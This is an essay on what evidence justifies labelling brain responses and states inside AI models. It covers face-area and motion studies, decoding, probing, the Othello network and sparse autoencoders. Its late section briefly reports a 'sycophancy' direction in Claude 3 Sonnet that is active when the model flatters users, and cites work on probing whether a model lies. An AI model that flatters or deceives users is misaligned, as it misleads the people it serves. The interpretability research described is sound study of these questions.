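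Quine could reply that the rabbit might be tracking parts of one dog, or stages in one dog's life. No experiment will rule that out, but it is simpler to suppose that the rabbit is tracking the dog itself, and scientists routinely choose between theories on the basis of simplicity. The reply is also less of a problem in the rabbit's case than in the linguist's, since nothing the rabbit does seems to depend on the difference.

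Ordinary alternatives such as *predator* and *medium-sized moving animal* are more likely to mislead the experimenter, because they predict different behaviour and translating the firing as "dog" can make him forget to test them. There may also be no English word with the right denotation. He could write that the cell fires for most dogs and some foxes, and that the rabbit then runs. This would be more accurate, but it would not be a translation, and it would leave open whether the firing means anything.

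## What evidence justifies the label given to a brain response?

In 1997 Nancy Kanwisher, Josh McDermott and Marvin Chun used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) to measure brain activity in people looking at pictures of faces and of other things, such as houses. fMRI detects changes in blood oxygen that follow the firing of nearby neurons. A small region on the underside of the brain responded more strongly to faces, and the team named it the fusiform face area. Researchers still use that name but disagree about whether it is the right one.

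The name goes beyond what the scans showed. A stronger average response to faces means the region carries some information about whether a face is in view, but we can't tell from it how much information there is or whether the rest of the brain uses it. In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026) sort the evidence for such labels into four kinds, which they call sensitivity, specificity, invariance and functionality. They try to describe what neuroscientists already count as evidence for a representation, and leave aside the philosophical question of what a representation is.

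### Four kinds of evidence

The first three are quantities based on mutual information. Let *s* be the feature that a response supposedly represents, *r* the response, I(*s*; *r*) the mutual information between them, and H the uncertainty about something, in bits. Then:

sensitivity = I(*s*; *r*) ÷ H(*s*)

specificity = I(*s*; *r*) ÷ H(*r*)

Sensitivity is the share of our uncertainty about the feature that the response removes. If it is 1, we could read the feature off the response without ever making a mistake. Specificity is the share of the response's own variation that the feature accounts for. Nobody expects a specificity of 1 from real neurons, because their firing also varies with noise, arousal and mind-wandering. (Doctors use the same two words for a test's rates of true positives and true negatives, which are different quantities. For the rabbit's cell, treated as a test for dogs,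 those rates are 0.9 and about 0.97.)

Invariance involves some other feature *n*, such as the lighting or the angle of view:

invariance = 1 − I(*n*; *r* | *s*) ÷ H(*r* | *s*)

H(*r* | *s*) is the variation in the response that remains once we know whether there is a face, and the fraction is the share of that variation that *n* explains. If the lighting explains none of it, the invariance to lighting is 1. The face area responds to faces from the front and from the side, which suggests invariance to viewing angle. Pohl and colleagues advise caution about this conclusion because it depends on not having found a difference.

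There is no formula for functionality. A response is functional if later processes get their information about the feature from it, which is a causal claim that correlations can't establish. Suppose activity from the face area spills over into a neighbouring patch of brain that plays no part in recognising anyone. Activity in the patch would correlate with the faces on the screen and with what the person says about them, but it wouldn't affect either.

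### Ripe apples

Pohl and colleagues use an imaginary experiment to show how a label can go wrong. A participant looks at 50 ripe red apples and 50 unripe green ones and decides whether to eat each one, while an experimenter looks for a brain response that represents ripeness. The experimenter finds a response that occurs for every ripe apple and no unripe one. Its sensitivity and specificity to ripeness are both 1, so the experimenter labels it "ripeness".

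He then tries a variety in which colour and ripeness are unrelated, with 25 apples of each combination. The response now occurs for every red apple, ripe or not. Its sensitivity to ripeness is 0 and its sensitivity to colour is 1. With ripeness as the feature of interest, its invariance to colour is 0, because colour explains all the variation in the response that ripeness does not explain. So "ripeness" was the wrong label, and "colour" is a better one.

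No calculation on the first batch could have exposed the mistake, even if the experimenter had thought of colour. Once ripeness was accounted for, there was no variation left for colour to explain, so the formula for invariance would have given zero divided by zero. He needed apples whose colour and ripeness varied separately. More generally, the measures can only compare a label with alternatives that somebody has thought of and managed to separate from it, and there is no formula for finding those alternatives.

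### Two labels for the rabbit's cell

The rabbit's cell fires for 90% of dogs and 30% of foxes. In the field, dogs and foxes each make up a tenth of what the rabbit comes across. In the laboratory, the experimenter presents dogs, foxes and other things in equal numbers. The table gives the three measures for two possible labels. For invariance, *n* is whether the thing is a dog, a fox or something else.

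| Measure | Field: dog | Field: dog or fox | Laboratory: dog | Laboratory: dog or fox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| Specificity | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Invariance | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

In the field, sensitivity is higher for "dog" and specificity is higher for "dog or fox". Both measures are calculated from the mutual information between the feature and the firing, which is 0.29 bits for "dog" and 0.34 bits for "dog or fox". Specificity divides this by the uncertainty about whether the cell will fire, which is the same for both labels. Sensitivity divides it by the uncertainty about the feature, which is 0.47 bits for "dog" and 0.72 bits for "dog or fox". An experimenter who asks how well he can tell from the firing what is in the field will therefore prefer "dog", while one who asks what explains the firing will prefer "dog or fox".

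In the laboratory, all three measures are higher for "dog", although the cell hasn't changed. Pohl and colleagues accept that their measures depend on how common each stimulus is. They note that neurons in the auditory system look more specific when the sounds have a natural mixture of properties, but that researchers often deliberately choose an unnatural mixture to separate features that usually occur together. These are good reasons for choosing a setting, but they don't imply that we can tell what the cell represents from measurements made in that setting.

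The apple example also raises a problem for the rabbit example. If the cell fires for all and only the "doggish" images on the retina, then once we hold the image fixed, the firing carries no information about whether there is a dog, just as the response to apples carried none about ripeness once colour was fixed. If that justified replacing the label "ripeness" with "colour", it also justifies replacing "dog" with "doggish image".

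In practice, researchers avoid this conclusion by varying the image in many ways at once. If a cell responds to dogs in any position and lighting, and also to barking, no single kind of image explains its firing. Pohl and colleagues consider it especially good evidence when a cell responds the same way to sight and sound, although a critic could still argue that the content is a list of images and sounds.

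### Faces or expertise?

The dispute about the face area resembles the problem with the apples. Most people have had years of practice at telling faces apart but hardly any at telling houses apart, so a stronger response to faces than to houses could come from the faces themselves or from the practice. Isabel Gauthier and colleagues argued that it comes from the practice, and that the region helps us tell apart the members of any category we know well enough.

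They tested this by separating expertise from faces. In a 1999 experiment they trained people to recognise greebles, a family of invented objects, and found that the face area's response to greebles increased with expertise. In 2000 they reported that the region responded more to birds in bird experts and more to cars in car experts. Defenders of the original label replied that greebles look rather like faces, and that faces still produce the strongest response even in experts.

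Pattern analysis gave another reason to doubt the label. In 2001 James Haxby and colleagues found that they could tell from activity in this part of the brain whether someone was looking at a face, even when they excluded the face area. So the face area isn't the only place with information about faces, and having that information can't justify its name.

Evidence about how the brain uses the response gives the label better support. According to Baker and colleagues, electrical stimulation of the face area makes people see something like a face, and damage to it can impair face recognition while sparing other visual abilities. This is a good reason to think the region helps us see faces. It is less decisive against Gauthier's view that the region serves expertise in general, because nearly everyone is an expert on faces, and stimulating such a region might well make people see what they know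 best. Stronger evidence would be a bird expert with damage there who could no longer recognise friends but could still tell similar birds apart.

### Pushing a monkey's judgement

The best-known experiment of this kind is about motion. Neurons in the middle temporal area (MT, also called V5) each respond most to movement in a particular direction. In 1990 Daniel Salzman, Kenneth Britten and William Newsome trained monkeys to watch a field of moving dots and report the overall direction with an eye movement. On some trials they passed a small current through an electrode near neurons that respond most to one direction. The monkeys reported that direction more often than they did when shown the same kind of dots without the current.

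Applying current to the neurons gives better evidence than recording from them. If the neurons had merely correlated with motion, like the idle patch next to the face area, activating them should have made no difference to the reports. Pohl and colleagues cite other interventions with consistent results. Chemical lesions of MT in monkeys impair the perception of motion specifically, as does disrupting the area in people with a magnetic pulse.

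Interventions can also help researchers choose between labels. When researchers stimulated the lateral intraparietal area instead of MT, they changed how quickly the subject reported a given direction. Pohl and colleagues take this as evidence that the lateral intraparietal area represents the strength of the evidence about motion, while MT represents the direction of motion.

Even so, showing that the brain uses a response doesn't establish what the response represents. The stimulated neurons might represent dots moving across the scene or an image moving across the retina, and the monkey would make the same eye movement in either case. David Bradley and colleagues used a display of a transparent rotating cylinder, which seems to reverse direction from time to time even though the display hasn't changed. They found that activity in MT predicted which direction the subject reported. The activity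 therefore follows more than the movement of the image, though this result is again a correlation.

Research on number illustrates the same gap between use and content. When researchers inactivated number-sensitive neurons in the parietal cortex of monkeys, the animals stopped responding to how many items they saw. But in one human study, the number that produced the strongest response in a patch of parietal cortex depended on the size of the items. The neurons clearly matter for judging number, but they may represent a mixture of number and size.

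### What a classifier can find

Many labels now depend on decoding instead of stimulation. An experimenter shows someone striped patterns at two angles and records activity in many small blocks of brain tissue, called voxels. The experimenter trains a classifier on part of the data to predict which pattern the person was seeing, then tests it on the rest. If it predicts better than chance, the activity carries information about the angle. Researchers use the same sort of classifier, called a probe, on artificial networks.

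Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, argue that many neuroscientists go on to draw a conclusion that doesn't follow. Their target, which they call the decoder's dictum, is the principle that being able to decode something from a pattern of activity is strong evidence that the pattern represents it. The best argument for the dictum runs roughly as follows:

1. Neurons pass on information by adding up the signals they receive, giving more weight to some than to others.
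2. A linear classifier, the usual kind in this research, also works by adding up weighted signals.
3. So if a linear classifier can read a feature from a brain region, the next region could read it too.
4. If the information is there in a form that the next region could read, the first region probably represents it.

Ritchie and colleagues reply that a linear classifier will use any difference between the two conditions, and that we seldom know which difference it has found. Researchers agree that the primary visual cortex, V1, represents the angle of lines. But we don't know why fMRI can decode the angle there, because voxels are coarser than the columns of cells that respond to each angle. The classifier may rely on slight imbalances in how the voxels sample the columns, on a larger bias in how V1 maps the visual field, or on responses to the edges of the stimulus. The label is right here,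 but the classifier may have succeeded for reasons unrelated to how V1 represents angles.

Judged by decoding accuracy, V1 would be wrongly labeled the motion area instead of MT. One fMRI study decoded the direction of motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and only 65% from MT. But most cells in MT encode direction, fewer than half of those in V1 are sensitive to motion at all, and Salzman's monkeys changed their reports when the current went into MT. Failure to decode a feature is equally unreliable as evidence that a region doesn't represent it. Julien Dubois and colleagues couldn't decode the identity of faces from fMRI scans of a region in macaques where recordings from single cells show that identity is strongly represented.

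Most of these examples involve fMRI. Recording directly from neurons would remove the oddities that come from voxels, but it would not solve the problem. Cells in the retina already carry all the visual information the brain will ever get about which object is in view, and nobody concludes that the retina recognises objects. *Multivariate pattern analysis and the search for neural representations* also denies that this kind of analysis can tell us which patterns represent stimulus categories.

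### Adding behaviour to the correlation

An obvious improvement is to check whether the decoded information is related to what people do. In one study, people judged the shapes of objects. Researchers could decode the category of shape from early visual areas whether or not people answered correctly, but from a later area, the lateral occipital cortex, only when they were right. This suggests that their answers depended on the later area.

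Ritchie and colleagues think this still isn't enough. Information in one region can reliably correlate with the information that guides behaviour without guiding behaviour itself, perhaps because another region must first convert it into a more convenient form. For example, V1 activity has predicted whether people were experiencing a visual illusion, but perhaps only because early processing affects the later processing that determines what they report.

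Brooke-Wilson (2019), in *Sources of Evidence for Neural Representation*, argues that the combined test can go wrong in both directions. Suppose we want to know whether the visual system represents heaviness. People look at objects, and a classifier decodes heaviness from their visual cortex, most accurately on the trials when they judge heaviness best. This could happen even if vision represents only texture. People could see that one object looks like rock and another like paper and infer which is heavier, while the classifier could use the same difference in texture.

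The test can also miss representations. Vision presumably involves many intermediate steps, such as registering the size of an object's image before correcting for distance. The results of these steps may never be available for a decision, in which case a person's answers would not reflect them.

Direct stimulation doesn't entirely solve the first problem. If people judge heaviness from texture, then stimulating cells that represent texture should change their judgements of heaviness, and an experimenter might label those cells "heaviness". As with the apples, the experimenter has to avoid this mistake by using objects whose texture doesn't predict their weight, such as foam painted to look like rock.

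Brooke-Wilson proposes looking for several related representations instead of one. The proposal comes from a theory that brain states represent things when the causal relations among the states mirror the relations among the things. A visual system that represents weight should use that representation to predict other things, such as how deeply a falling object will dent a pillow. If we could decode both the weight and the expected dent, the case for the label "weight" would be stronger.

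This is a good suggestion, but decoding more features isn't enough by itself. Something that looks like rock also looks as though it would dent a pillow, so texture could explain both results. The proposal works best when weight and texture lead to different predictions, for instance after someone has learned that this particular rock is hollow.

### Information, usable information and use

Scientists mean different things by "represents", which is part of the trouble. Baker and colleagues distinguish three levels. At the first, a state represents whatever it carries information about, so even leaves and heartbeats count as representing things. At the second, the information must also be useful for the system's goals or be in a format that a later stage could use, and many researchers look for both. At the third, the system must actually use the information.

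A rat's brain might carry information about the texture of a maze's walls in a readable form, but the texture doesn't help the rat find the way out unless it can climb them. Its retina carries useful information about which objects are in front of it, but in a form that needs much more processing. The levels help clarify what each experiment supports. Decoding studies mostly support claims at the second level, while the experiments that stimulated MT, and those that stimulated or lesioned the face area, support claims at the third.

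The second level allows for error, but only if the researcher assumes what the brain area's task is. People sometimes see a face in an electrical socket. Suppose the face area responded to such sockets exactly as it does to faces. At the first level, it would represent faces or face-like objects, and both responses would be correct. At the second level, if we assume that its task is to identify other people, the response to the socket is a mistake. Baker and colleagues concede that the second level offers no way to settle disagreements about what the task is. We would label the rabbit's cell "dog" or "predator" depending on which animals we assumed it was there to detect.

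The third level doesn't settle what a brain response represents either. The frog uses its "bug detectors" to catch prey, but philosophers still disagree about what those detectors represent.

Baker and colleagues don't rank the levels, because each suits a different kind of research. *Representation with a capital 'R'*, by contrast, reserves the capital letter for states that have a functional use within a system and argues that both neuroscience and AI research should pay more attention to them. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) define a pattern of activity as representing information about the world if its function is to convey that information to later regions, which use it to produce successful behaviour.

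### What researchers say when asked

If most neuroscientists shared that definition, they should be more willing to say that a region represents faces once they learn that other regions use its output. *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences* (Favela and Machery, 2023) tested this and several related ideas with a survey. Of the 736 people who completed it, the main analysis covered 177 neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and 184 philosophers.

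Each participant read short descriptions of experiments in which part of the brain responded to faces. They then rated six ways of describing the response, on a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree). Three of these implied that the response had content: that it *represented* the faces, *identified* them or was *about* them. Two were causal, *responding* and *processing*, and the last was *carrying information*. There were four studies:

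- In the first, some participants read about a single neuron and others about a whole brain area. This made almost no difference.
- In the second, the area responded either to faces alone or to houses as well. Psychologists were clearly more willing to say that it represented faces if it responded only to them. For neuroscientists the effect was too small to be statistically significant.
- In the third, some participants also learned that the area belonged to a larger network for recognising faces. There was no detectable effect on whether they said that it represented faces.
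- In the fourth, an area that normally responded to faces responded once to a house. Neuroscientists and psychologists were unwilling to say that it had misrepresented the house.

The scientists were willing to say that the brain was responding to faces, processing them or carrying information about them. In the first study, their average answer on whether it was "representing" faces was "neither agree nor disagree", and individual answers clustered around the middle rather than splitting between strong agreement and strong disagreement. Yet a large majority said elsewhere in the survey that cognition involves representations.

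Favela and Machery conclude that the concept may be too imprecise for the way scientists use it, and that scientists should consider reforming or abandoning it. In a commentary, the philosopher Andrew Richmond (2023) objects that the survey's design doesn't suit its purpose, and that their conclusion depends on an implausible assumption about scientific concepts.

The results also have a less worrying explanation. By the standards of Pohl and colleagues, a single recording is thin evidence for any label, since it doesn't test most of the rival features or show what would happen if someone stimulated the area, so a careful scientist might well answer "neither agree nor disagree". This explanation fits the third study less well, because learning that an area is part of a face-recognition network should give the label some support. It doesn't explain the fourth at all. Someone who thinks the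 area represents faces, and sees it give its usual response to a house, should be at least tempted to call that response an error.

### Labels as aids to modelling

Scientists may not need a precise concept of representation to use these labels well, a view Richmond takes in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?* Richmond asks what thinking of a region as representing faces helps scientists do. Philosophers usually assume that "this region represents faces" attributes a special property to the region, and then try to define that property, a question Richmond sets aside.

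Someone who found a computer on a beach and wanted to know how it worked would probably treat some voltages as 1s and others as 0s, guess that the machine was adding numbers, and look for circuits that could carry digits. Thinking about arithmetic would help them discover how the voltages affect one another. Researchers did something similar with the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device for calculating the positions of the sun and moon. They describe one of its parts, a pin that slides in a slot, in terms of an irregularity in the moon's motion. This description helps them understand how the gears fit together, whether or not the pin really represents the moon.

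On Richmond's account, labels for brain regions work the same way. Edges, shapes, the layout of eyes and mouth, and whether something is a face are related in the world. If the brain moves through states that correspond to each of these in turn, those relations are a good model of what causes what inside it. Calling the last region a face area specifies which relations to use. The label is justified if the resulting model is accurate and explains the ability we are interested in.

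Richmond argues that the dispute between Kanwisher and Gauthier is about which tasks the region contributes to, and by what operations, rather than whether it has the property of representing faces and only faces. We should call it a face area if it only helps us recognise faces, using operations specific to faces, but we need a broader label if it uses the same operations to tell birds apart. Experiments can decide this without a definition of representation, and Gauthier tried to do so with experiments on greebles and birds.

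The account also gets the apples right, because a model based on colour predicts the response to a ripe green apple and one based on ripeness doesn't. Its implications for the rabbit are less clear. If we want to explain what makes the cell fire, *medium-sized four-legged shape* gives the most accurate model, and *predator* gives a very inaccurate one if nearly all the firings are false alarms. But if we want to explain how rabbits avoid being eaten, a model that never mentions predators leaves out what the running is for. Richmond can accept both labels, for different purposes. That is a sensible way to do science, but it gives up the idea that one of them is what the firing means.

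A label is harder to justify when the brain makes errors. Richmond treats "misrepresentation" as a label for cases that a model can ignore. The brain sometimes categorises other things as faces because of tiredness, noise or too much coffee, and a model that covered every such case would be more complicated without explaining much more. Scientists can set these cases aside as failures, much as mineralogists call some crystals imperfect. When the failures form a revealing pattern, as with seeing faces in electrical sockets, scientists can include them in the model.

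This seems wrong about people. If a man waves at a stranger because he takes her for his sister, he has made a mistake, whatever anyone wants to model. Richmond could answer that the account is about labels for brain activity and doesn't have to cover beliefs. Whether the rabbit's cell was in error when it fired at a fox would then depend on our purposes. Many philosophers would find that hard to accept, but it fits the fourth study in the survey, where neuroscientists wouldn't say that an area which normally responds to faces had misrepresented a house.

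## Do the labels put on states inside AI models pass the same tests?

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that AI researchers were fooling themselves with the names they gave to parts of their programs. A programmer would call the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND and then find it easy to believe that the program understood something. McDermott called such names "wishful mnemonics". He suggested calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether the programmer could still convince himself or anyone else that it implemented part of understanding. Read the Sequences' *Truly Part of You* repeats another of his examples, a program that records that happiness is a state of mind by linking the symbols HAPPINESS and STATE-OF-MIND. If we rename the second symbol G1073, the program runs as before, but it no longer seems to contain any knowledge about minds.

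Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, finds the same habit in later AI, both in words such as "neural" and "learning" and in the names of tests. A machine can beat people on a "reading comprehension" test by exploiting statistical shortcuts in the questions, and still be poor at comprehending what it reads. Mitchell thinks such names can affect how experts think about their own systems, even if the experts know the names are only shorthand.

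McDermott's programmers chose their names before the program had done anything. Researchers who study trained networks usually record a state before they name it, so they have some evidence for the name. But his test is still useful. Suppose we rename a network's "dog feature" "direction 4071" and ask what the experiments let us say about it. The weakest claim would be that direction 4071 correlates with dogs, or with talk of dogs. A much stronger claim would be that the network uses it as information about dogs. The label "dog" doesn't distinguish between these claims.

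### What a probe's accuracy measures

*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives the example of testing whether the first layer of a translation model carries information about whether a sentence is in English or French. As in the decoding studies of the brain, we record the activations that many sentences produce, train a probe to predict the language from them, and test the probe on new sentences. Training the probe doesn't change the translation model.

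The probe's accuracy is the share of these new sentences that it gets right. Researchers train it using cross-entropy loss, which also depends on how confident the probe was. For a single sentence, the loss is −log₂ of the probability that the probe gave to the correct answer, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.15 bits, 0.5 gives 1 bit, and 0.1 gives 3.3 bits.

This loss has a direct connection with mutual information, which Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, uses to define what it is for a network's activations to carry information about a property. A probe's expected loss can't be lower than the uncertainty about the property that remains once we know the activations. Therefore:

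mutual information ≥ H(property) − expected loss.

If half the sentences are in French, the initial uncertainty is 1 bit, and a probe with an average loss of 0.2 bits shows that the layer carries at least about 0.8 bits of information. A high loss doesn't show that the layer carries little information, because a better probe might have found more.

Researchers prefer small, usually linear probes to the most powerful ones available. A network's activations preserve nearly everything about the input, so a powerful probe could compute almost any property of a sentence itself, just as a powerful enough classifier could recognise objects from the activity of a retina. If a small probe succeeds, later layers of the network could probably read the property too. Yetman compares this to a scavenger hunt. If a child can follow the clues, an adult surely can too, but a very clever person's success doesn't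 mean that everyone can follow them.

In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to check whether a probe's accuracy depends too much on what the probe itself learns. The experimenter gives each word an arbitrary label unrelated to its grammar and trains the same kind of probe to predict these labels, which it can do only by memorising them. Suppose a probe identifies parts of speech with 95% accuracy and the arbitrary labels with 92%. Its success with parts of speech is then weak evidence about the network, because a probe of that kind could have learned nearly any set of labels. If it had scored only 60% on the arbitrary labels, we would have more reason to think that the network's activations already sort words by part of speech.

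Harding interprets such checks as ways to choose probes that could plausibly stand in for the rest of the network. The later layers presumably don't recover a word's part of speech by memorising a list, so a probe that memorises one is a poor guide to what those layers can read. A probe that passes the check supports the label "part of speech is easy to read from this state". This is a stronger claim than correlation, but it is still only about what the network *could* use.

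### True sentences and their negations

A state can also pass these checks and have the wrong label. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell published "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying". The following year, Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann used that paper's true and false statements to train probes on the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model. According to Yetman, the probes told true statements from false ones with 72% to 97% accuracy across six sets. When Levinstein and Herrmann tested the probes on negated versions of the same statements, accuracy fell sharply, and some probes did worse than chance.

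Random guessing would have been right about half the time, so a score below chance suggests that some probes were detecting something that changes little when we insert "not", perhaps how often the sentence's main words occur together. "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is not the capital of France" both contain a familiar combination of words, but only the first is true. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably found a feature that correlates with truth in the original sets but not in slightly more general ones.

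This is the same problem as in the ripe apples example, with the negated sentences playing the role of the second variety of apple. The results support the label "correlates with truth in simple affirmative sentences" but count against the label "truth".

Yetman thinks we shouldn't be too discouraged. If every probe we try fails, we have fairly good evidence that the information isn't there. A probe that succeeds by detecting some other feature has still found information about truth, though indirectly, and indirect correlations aren't always spurious. For example, cells in the primary visual cortex respond most directly to patterns on the retina, but the brain processes their activity as information about objects.

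That is correct, but we call the visual cells' activity information about objects partly because the rest of the brain uses it to deal with objects. The original probing experiments did not show that LLaMA used the feature to deal with truth. In 2025 Herrmann and Levinstein published four requirements for saying that a language model has an internal representation of belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state that marks both a sentence and its negation as true would presumably fail the coherence requirement.

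### Harding's three criteria

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding wanted criteria that experimenters could test. She divides a network at some layer into the part that produces a pattern of activations and the part that receives it. The pattern represents a property, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, if it meets three conditions:

- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
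- **Use:** the network uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** it is possible, at least in principle, for the activations to misrepresent the property of a particular input.

She regards these conditions as building blocks that different theories of content can share, and doesn't claim that they are necessary and sufficient for representation.

The test for information is whether we can train a successful probe. For use, we alter the activations so that they carry less information about the property, leave everything else as it was, and see whether the network performs worse. Harding calls this an "ablate" intervention. The difficulty is that we don't know how the later layers read the activations. Her solution is to use many plausible probes as substitutes for the later layers. If *h* is the original activation, *a*(*h*) the altered one and *g* a probe for the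 property, then the alteration must satisfy

H(*g*(*a*(*h*))) > H(*g*(*h*))

for every plausible successful probe *g*. In words, all the probes must become less certain. Meanwhile, probes for every other property must give nearly the same predictions as before.

In the sentence "The man with the children ___ at us", a language model has to choose between "waves" and "wave". If we remove information about which nouns are singular from the model's activations and it no longer prefers "waves", it seems to have been using that information. But if the same change also scrambled information about which noun goes with the verb, that could explain the result equally well. The condition on other probes is meant to rule out this second explanation.

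The test for misrepresentation works in the opposite direction. Harding imagines that the model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects this is because it has represented "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher changes the activations so that the probes' output moves towards "noun", again leaving other properties alone. If BERT then becomes more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical, the original activations misrepresented the word. Otherwise, the researcher's explanation was wrong.

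This allows for error, which bare co-variation couldn't, because a state can carry plenty of information about a property in general and still be wrong on one occasion. However, the experimenter has to specify the property and what counts as good performance, and the result depends on those choices. Suppose the rabbit's cell fires at a hungry fox, and we silence it because there is no dog. The rabbit stays where it is and the fox eats it. Silencing the cell made performance worse, so the firing doesn't count as misrepresenting whether there was a dog, even though the experimenter calls it a "dog cell" and no dog was there. With the label "danger", correcting the cell always helps, because it stops the rabbit from running away from a harmless spaniel but never stops it from running away from a hungry fox.

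Strictly, silencing the cell breaks Harding's rule about leaving other properties alone, because it changes what the cell indicates about dogs, foxes and danger together. A network layer with thousands of numbers gives more ways to change one thing without changing another. If two properties still can't be separated, Harding accepts that which one the state represents may be indeterminate.

### Erasing a property

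Experimenters can only approximate these ideal interventions, and Harding doubts that some popular methods do so well enough. One method, iterative null-space projection, trains a linear probe for a property, then flattens the activations along the directions the probe relies on, so that the probe does no better than chance. It repeats this with a new probe trained on what remains, until no linear probe can find the property. If the network now performs worse, that seems to show that it had been using the property.

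Harding makes two objections. First, the method only removes what linear probes can read. Its inventors showed that a non-linear probe could still recover the property afterwards, so a network that reads the property non-linearly may still have access to it. Second, there is no reason to expect the method to leave other properties alone. The directions that carry one property may overlap with those that carry another, and some overlap is inevitable if the activations carry more properties than they have dimensions. The method is also more drastic than necessary, because it makes the probes as uncertain as possible when the test only requires them to be less certain.

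So if performance falls after such an erasure, we can conclude that the network was using something in those directions, though not necessarily the property. The network may still have been using the property even if performance doesn't fall. Harding allows that the method still gives coarse evidence about whether a network uses a property.

Another method replaces activations instead of erasing anything. To find out whether a state represents someone's sex, we could give a model the sentences "The doctor told the patient she was unwell" and "The doctor told the patient he was unwell", and copy the activations from one run into the other. Since only the pronoun differs, this seems to change only one property. But it assumes that the copied activations represent their own sentence correctly. Networks often make mistakes that people find hard to predict from the input, and explaining those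 mistakes was one of the main reasons to look inside the networks.

### A network trained on Othello

The best-known experiment to combine probes with interventions used a small network and the board game Othello. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained the network on millions of game transcripts, which listed moves such as A4, E6 and B3 but didn't describe the rules or the board. At its best, the network continued games with legal moves 99.99% of the time. Li and colleagues then retrained it on transcripts that left out a quarter of all possible games, and tested it on ordinary games. It made legal moves 99.98% of the time, so it can't just have memorised which move followed which sequence.

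They also trained probes to predict what was on each square from the network's activations. At first, only non-linear probes succeeded. Later that year, Neel Nanda and colleagues obtained good results with linear probes by labelling each square "mine", "yours" or empty, from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of black, white or empty. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one set of labels into the other, so both contain the same information about the board. But only "mine" and "yours" fit the way the network arranges its activations.

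Up to this point, the evidence supported only the claim that the state of the board is easy to read from these activations. Nanda and colleagues then changed the activations during a game by adding a vector that flipped one square from "yours" to "mine" or the other way round, and the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) considers the objection that correlations are easy to find, and thinks that this kind of intervention makes a stronger case that the network represents what is on the square.

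It does, and it comes closest of the results in this section to justifying the label "used as information about X". The predictions changed in the way the label implied, whereas a general disruption would have made them worse. The label needs one qualification, because Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game the network often determines its next move before it has computed the state of the board. By then nearly every empty square is a legal move, so the network can predict a move from which squares are empty, without the rest of the board state.

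Yetman uses these experiments to argue that language models sometimes rely on genuine representations instead of memorised pairs of inputs and outputs. On Yetman's account, an internal state represents a feature if the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state helps cause that behaviour. Behaviour is robust if it survives small changes in the circumstances.

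These conditions exclude a lot. A map of Toronto carries information about which inks the printer had in stock, but it doesn't represent the ink for a driver, who doesn't use the map for anything related to ink. The conditions are also less tied to particular tasks than Harding's, since a map of Toronto should help to explain trips between any two points in the city.

Yetman leaves out Harding's third condition because accurate representations don't always lead to success. Someone who consistently holds an accurate map upside down will get lost, and a map that is right only about the highways is good enough for a driver who stays on them. These examples show that we can't identify errors just by looking for failures, but they don't show that we can do without an account of error. If the driver later leaves the highway, we will want to say that the map was wrong about the side streets.

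Without such an account, the conditions also don't determine which label is right. The rabbit's cell could meet them as a state about dogs or as one about danger, because running away is related to both. Yetman's account is meant to show only that language models have representations, and Yetman acknowledges that it doesn't explain what determines their content.

### Naming directions from the texts that excite them

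A probe can find only properties that researchers have thought to look for. Since about 2023, many researchers have used sparse autoencoders to avoid this limitation. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that converts a pattern of activations from the model under study into a much longer list of numbers, then converts that list back. Researchers train it to reproduce the original pattern accurately while keeping nearly all the numbers in the list at zero. Each number corresponds to a direction in the model's activations, so the autoencoder in effect describes each pattern as the sum of a few directions from a very large set.

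The directions come without names, so researchers name one by collecting the texts that activate it most strongly and looking for what those texts have in common. When there are millions of directions, they have a language model read the texts and write a short description. They can test the description by checking how well it predicts which new texts will activate the direction.

In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a leading language model at the time. Their largest autoencoder had 34 million directions. Chalmers reports that just under half of them seemed interpretable, and that Claude itself did the interpreting. One direction responded especially to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and to pictures of it. Others seemed to correspond to Rwanda, neuroscience and just over half of London's boroughs.

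Naming a state from its strongest responses can hide its other causes. Suppose, as before, that the rabbit's cell fires fastest for 50 of the dogs, and more slowly for the other dogs and the foxes that set it off. Anyone who looked only at the 50 strongest responses would see only dogs and label the cell "dog", without learning that foxes also set it off. They would also miss the ten dogs that don't set it off. Similarly, Chalmers notes that other bridges can activate the Golden Gate Bridge direction.

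A label can also name something a direction helps cause rather than something it represents. One direction that Templeton and colleagues labelled "sycophancy" is active when the model flatters the user. Chalmers points out that someone can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, let alone thinking about it. So the direction might represent sycophancy, or it might help cause sycophantic behaviour without representing it, as adrenalin helps make someone's hands shake without representing shaking. The same question arises for directions named after emotions.

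In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues ran sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights and found that the resulting directions, when labelled automatically, scored about as interpretable as those from trained models. A model with random weights has learned nothing, and its states serve no function. Its activations still depend on the words it receives, which is apparently enough for many directions to get a sensible description. A good score is therefore evidence that a direction correlates with X in text, but by itself it gives no reason to think that training produced the correlation or that the model relies on it.

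Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose compared autoencoders trained on the same model and the same data from different random starting values. In one case, autoencoders with about 131,000 directions shared only 30% of them. Each autoencoder may still have found something real, since they could accurately pick out different things the model represents. But it is hard to regard any one autoencoder's list as the definitive list of what the model represents.

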